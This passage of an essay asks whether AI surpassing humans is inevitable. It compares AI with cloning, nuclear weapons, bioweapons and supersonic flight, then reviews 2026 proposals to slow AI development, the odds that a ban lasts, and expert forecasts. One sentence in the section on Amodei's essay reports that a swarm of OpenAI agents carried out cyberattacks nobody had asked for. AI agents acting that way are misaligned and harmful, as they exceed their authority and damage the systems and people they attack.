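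In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) regard the leading disputes about AI's future as more about the philosophy of technological change than about material facts. That seems true of Mechanize's broadest claim, which is hard to test. The narrower claim that people never hold back a technology they could build is easier to check.

### Technologies that people held back

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, but the United States has no federal ban, so the law doesn't fully explain why. The method was wasteful and dangerous, with one live lamb from 277 attempts, and most scientists found trying it on people repugnant. Countries also had little to gain, since those that refused to clone people did not fall behind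 those that allowed it. Grace thinks human genetic enhancement is a more telling case, because it could make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it.

Although nuclear weapons offer a great advantage, only nine countries had them by 2025. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s. Making the material for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors can find. The superpowers also protected many allies that went without the bomb, and other countries faced sanctions for seeking it. In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, Maas took this history as evidence that the spread of a powerful weapon is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence that people can prevent such a weapon from existing, since the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb and let five states keep theirs. A similar treaty for AI might limit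 who has the strongest systems, but a single superhuman system held by one government would be enough for AI to surpass people.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspections. The United States had already given up its own, partly because germs were unreliable weapons and it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In the game's terms, p was close to zero, so the ban worked mainly on countries that saw little to gain by breaking it.

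Supersonic airliners show how restraint can end. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel for too few seats, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal that ban, and the American company Boom flew a supersonic prototype. Supersonic airliners may fail again, but after half a century of restraint people still want to build them.

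AI is harder to hold back than any of these in one respect, because developers can sell each improvement. It is also easier to copy than a bomb, and the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden work. But like nuclear weapons, leading models require equipment whose supply governments could monitor. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much power as a town, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

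Better methods would weaken limits on chips. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues tentatively estimate, it would be nearly 7,800 times smaller after five years. Work that once needed a vast data centre might then fit in an ordinary office. The limits would have to keep tightening or extend to research on methods.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

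*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published on 28 July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That option would require something like the inspections in the game.

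In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose halting progress.

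The US government declined to impose a slowdown. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and warned about China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to go ahead by themselves. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord may improve detection, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

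Amodei (2026) outlined a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

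*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. But such limits would still allow AI to surpass people.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Others objected that the plan was far too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a forecasting model's estimates of how long the waits would delay two milestones if developers kept to them throughout.

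| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. All the figures are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on how much AI speeds up research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85, when Häggström thinks the driver has to stop.

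Another objection concerns Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, and that the safety practices they copy are still inadequate.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that it has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a stop, but only the first bears on feasibility. Whether a stop is possible depends on how China would respond if the United States offered to stop too. Lifland, a leading advocate of a pause, would find out by pausing American development as soon as possible and seeking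 a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

VandeHei and Allen point out that Amodei's first essay had produced no new laws after eleven weeks. That is a short time, and the politics may change. Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. The United States and China have also arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline commits them to much less than inspecting each other's data centres would, but agreements between rivals often start small.

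### Delay and permanent prevention

Most of these proposals are meant to buy time, so even if they succeed, AI could still surpass people a little later. Prevention defeats the argument only if it lasts for ever, and perhaps no ban could. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries.

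That calculation assumes that the risk of collapse never falls. Governments might become better at detecting violations, or people might grow up thinking of superhuman AI as they now think of human cloning. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the ban would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The risk could also rise if ordinary computers kept improving, because smaller and smaller groups could then do the forbidden work.

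Even a ban that is bound to collapse eventually could outlast humanity. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and people had a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year while it held, extinction would come first about one time in eleven. In those cases AI would never surpass people. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI surpassing people would not be inevitable even if every ban were bound to fail in the end.

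### Likely by some date

Forecasts seem useful here because a forecaster can take account of races, bans and shortages without settling each dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

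Company leaders expect comparable systems much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports when Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports the estimate of Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind. In the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei discusses what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center".

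| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Median superforecaster | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses" | Within a few years |

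The milestones differ, which explains some of the gap, and none quite amounts to surpassing the most able people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Company leaders also have a commercial interest in early dates, but their recent predictions have been more accurate than that might suggest. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters had been further off than either. This is a good reason to take the early dates seriously, though accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of when progress might stall. Chalmers lists older forecasts that were far too early, including Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's singularity by 2021.

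The forecasts do not show that AI will inevitably surpass people, whichever dates are right. The panel's dates assume that AI reaches the milestone this century, so they do not show how likely that is. Legg's 65 per cent leaves a 35 per cent chance of "later" or "never". Even a 99 per cent chance that AI surpasses people by 2100 would make it inevitable only if the remaining 1 per cent was all "later".

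A forecast can also be nearly certain because people are very unlikely to make a choice that is still open to them. The world's airlines will almost certainly fly tomorrow, but governments could ground them, as they grounded most flights in 2020. Forecasts about AI likewise depend partly on what developers and governments decide. Amodei expects his "country of geniuses" within a few years, and also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
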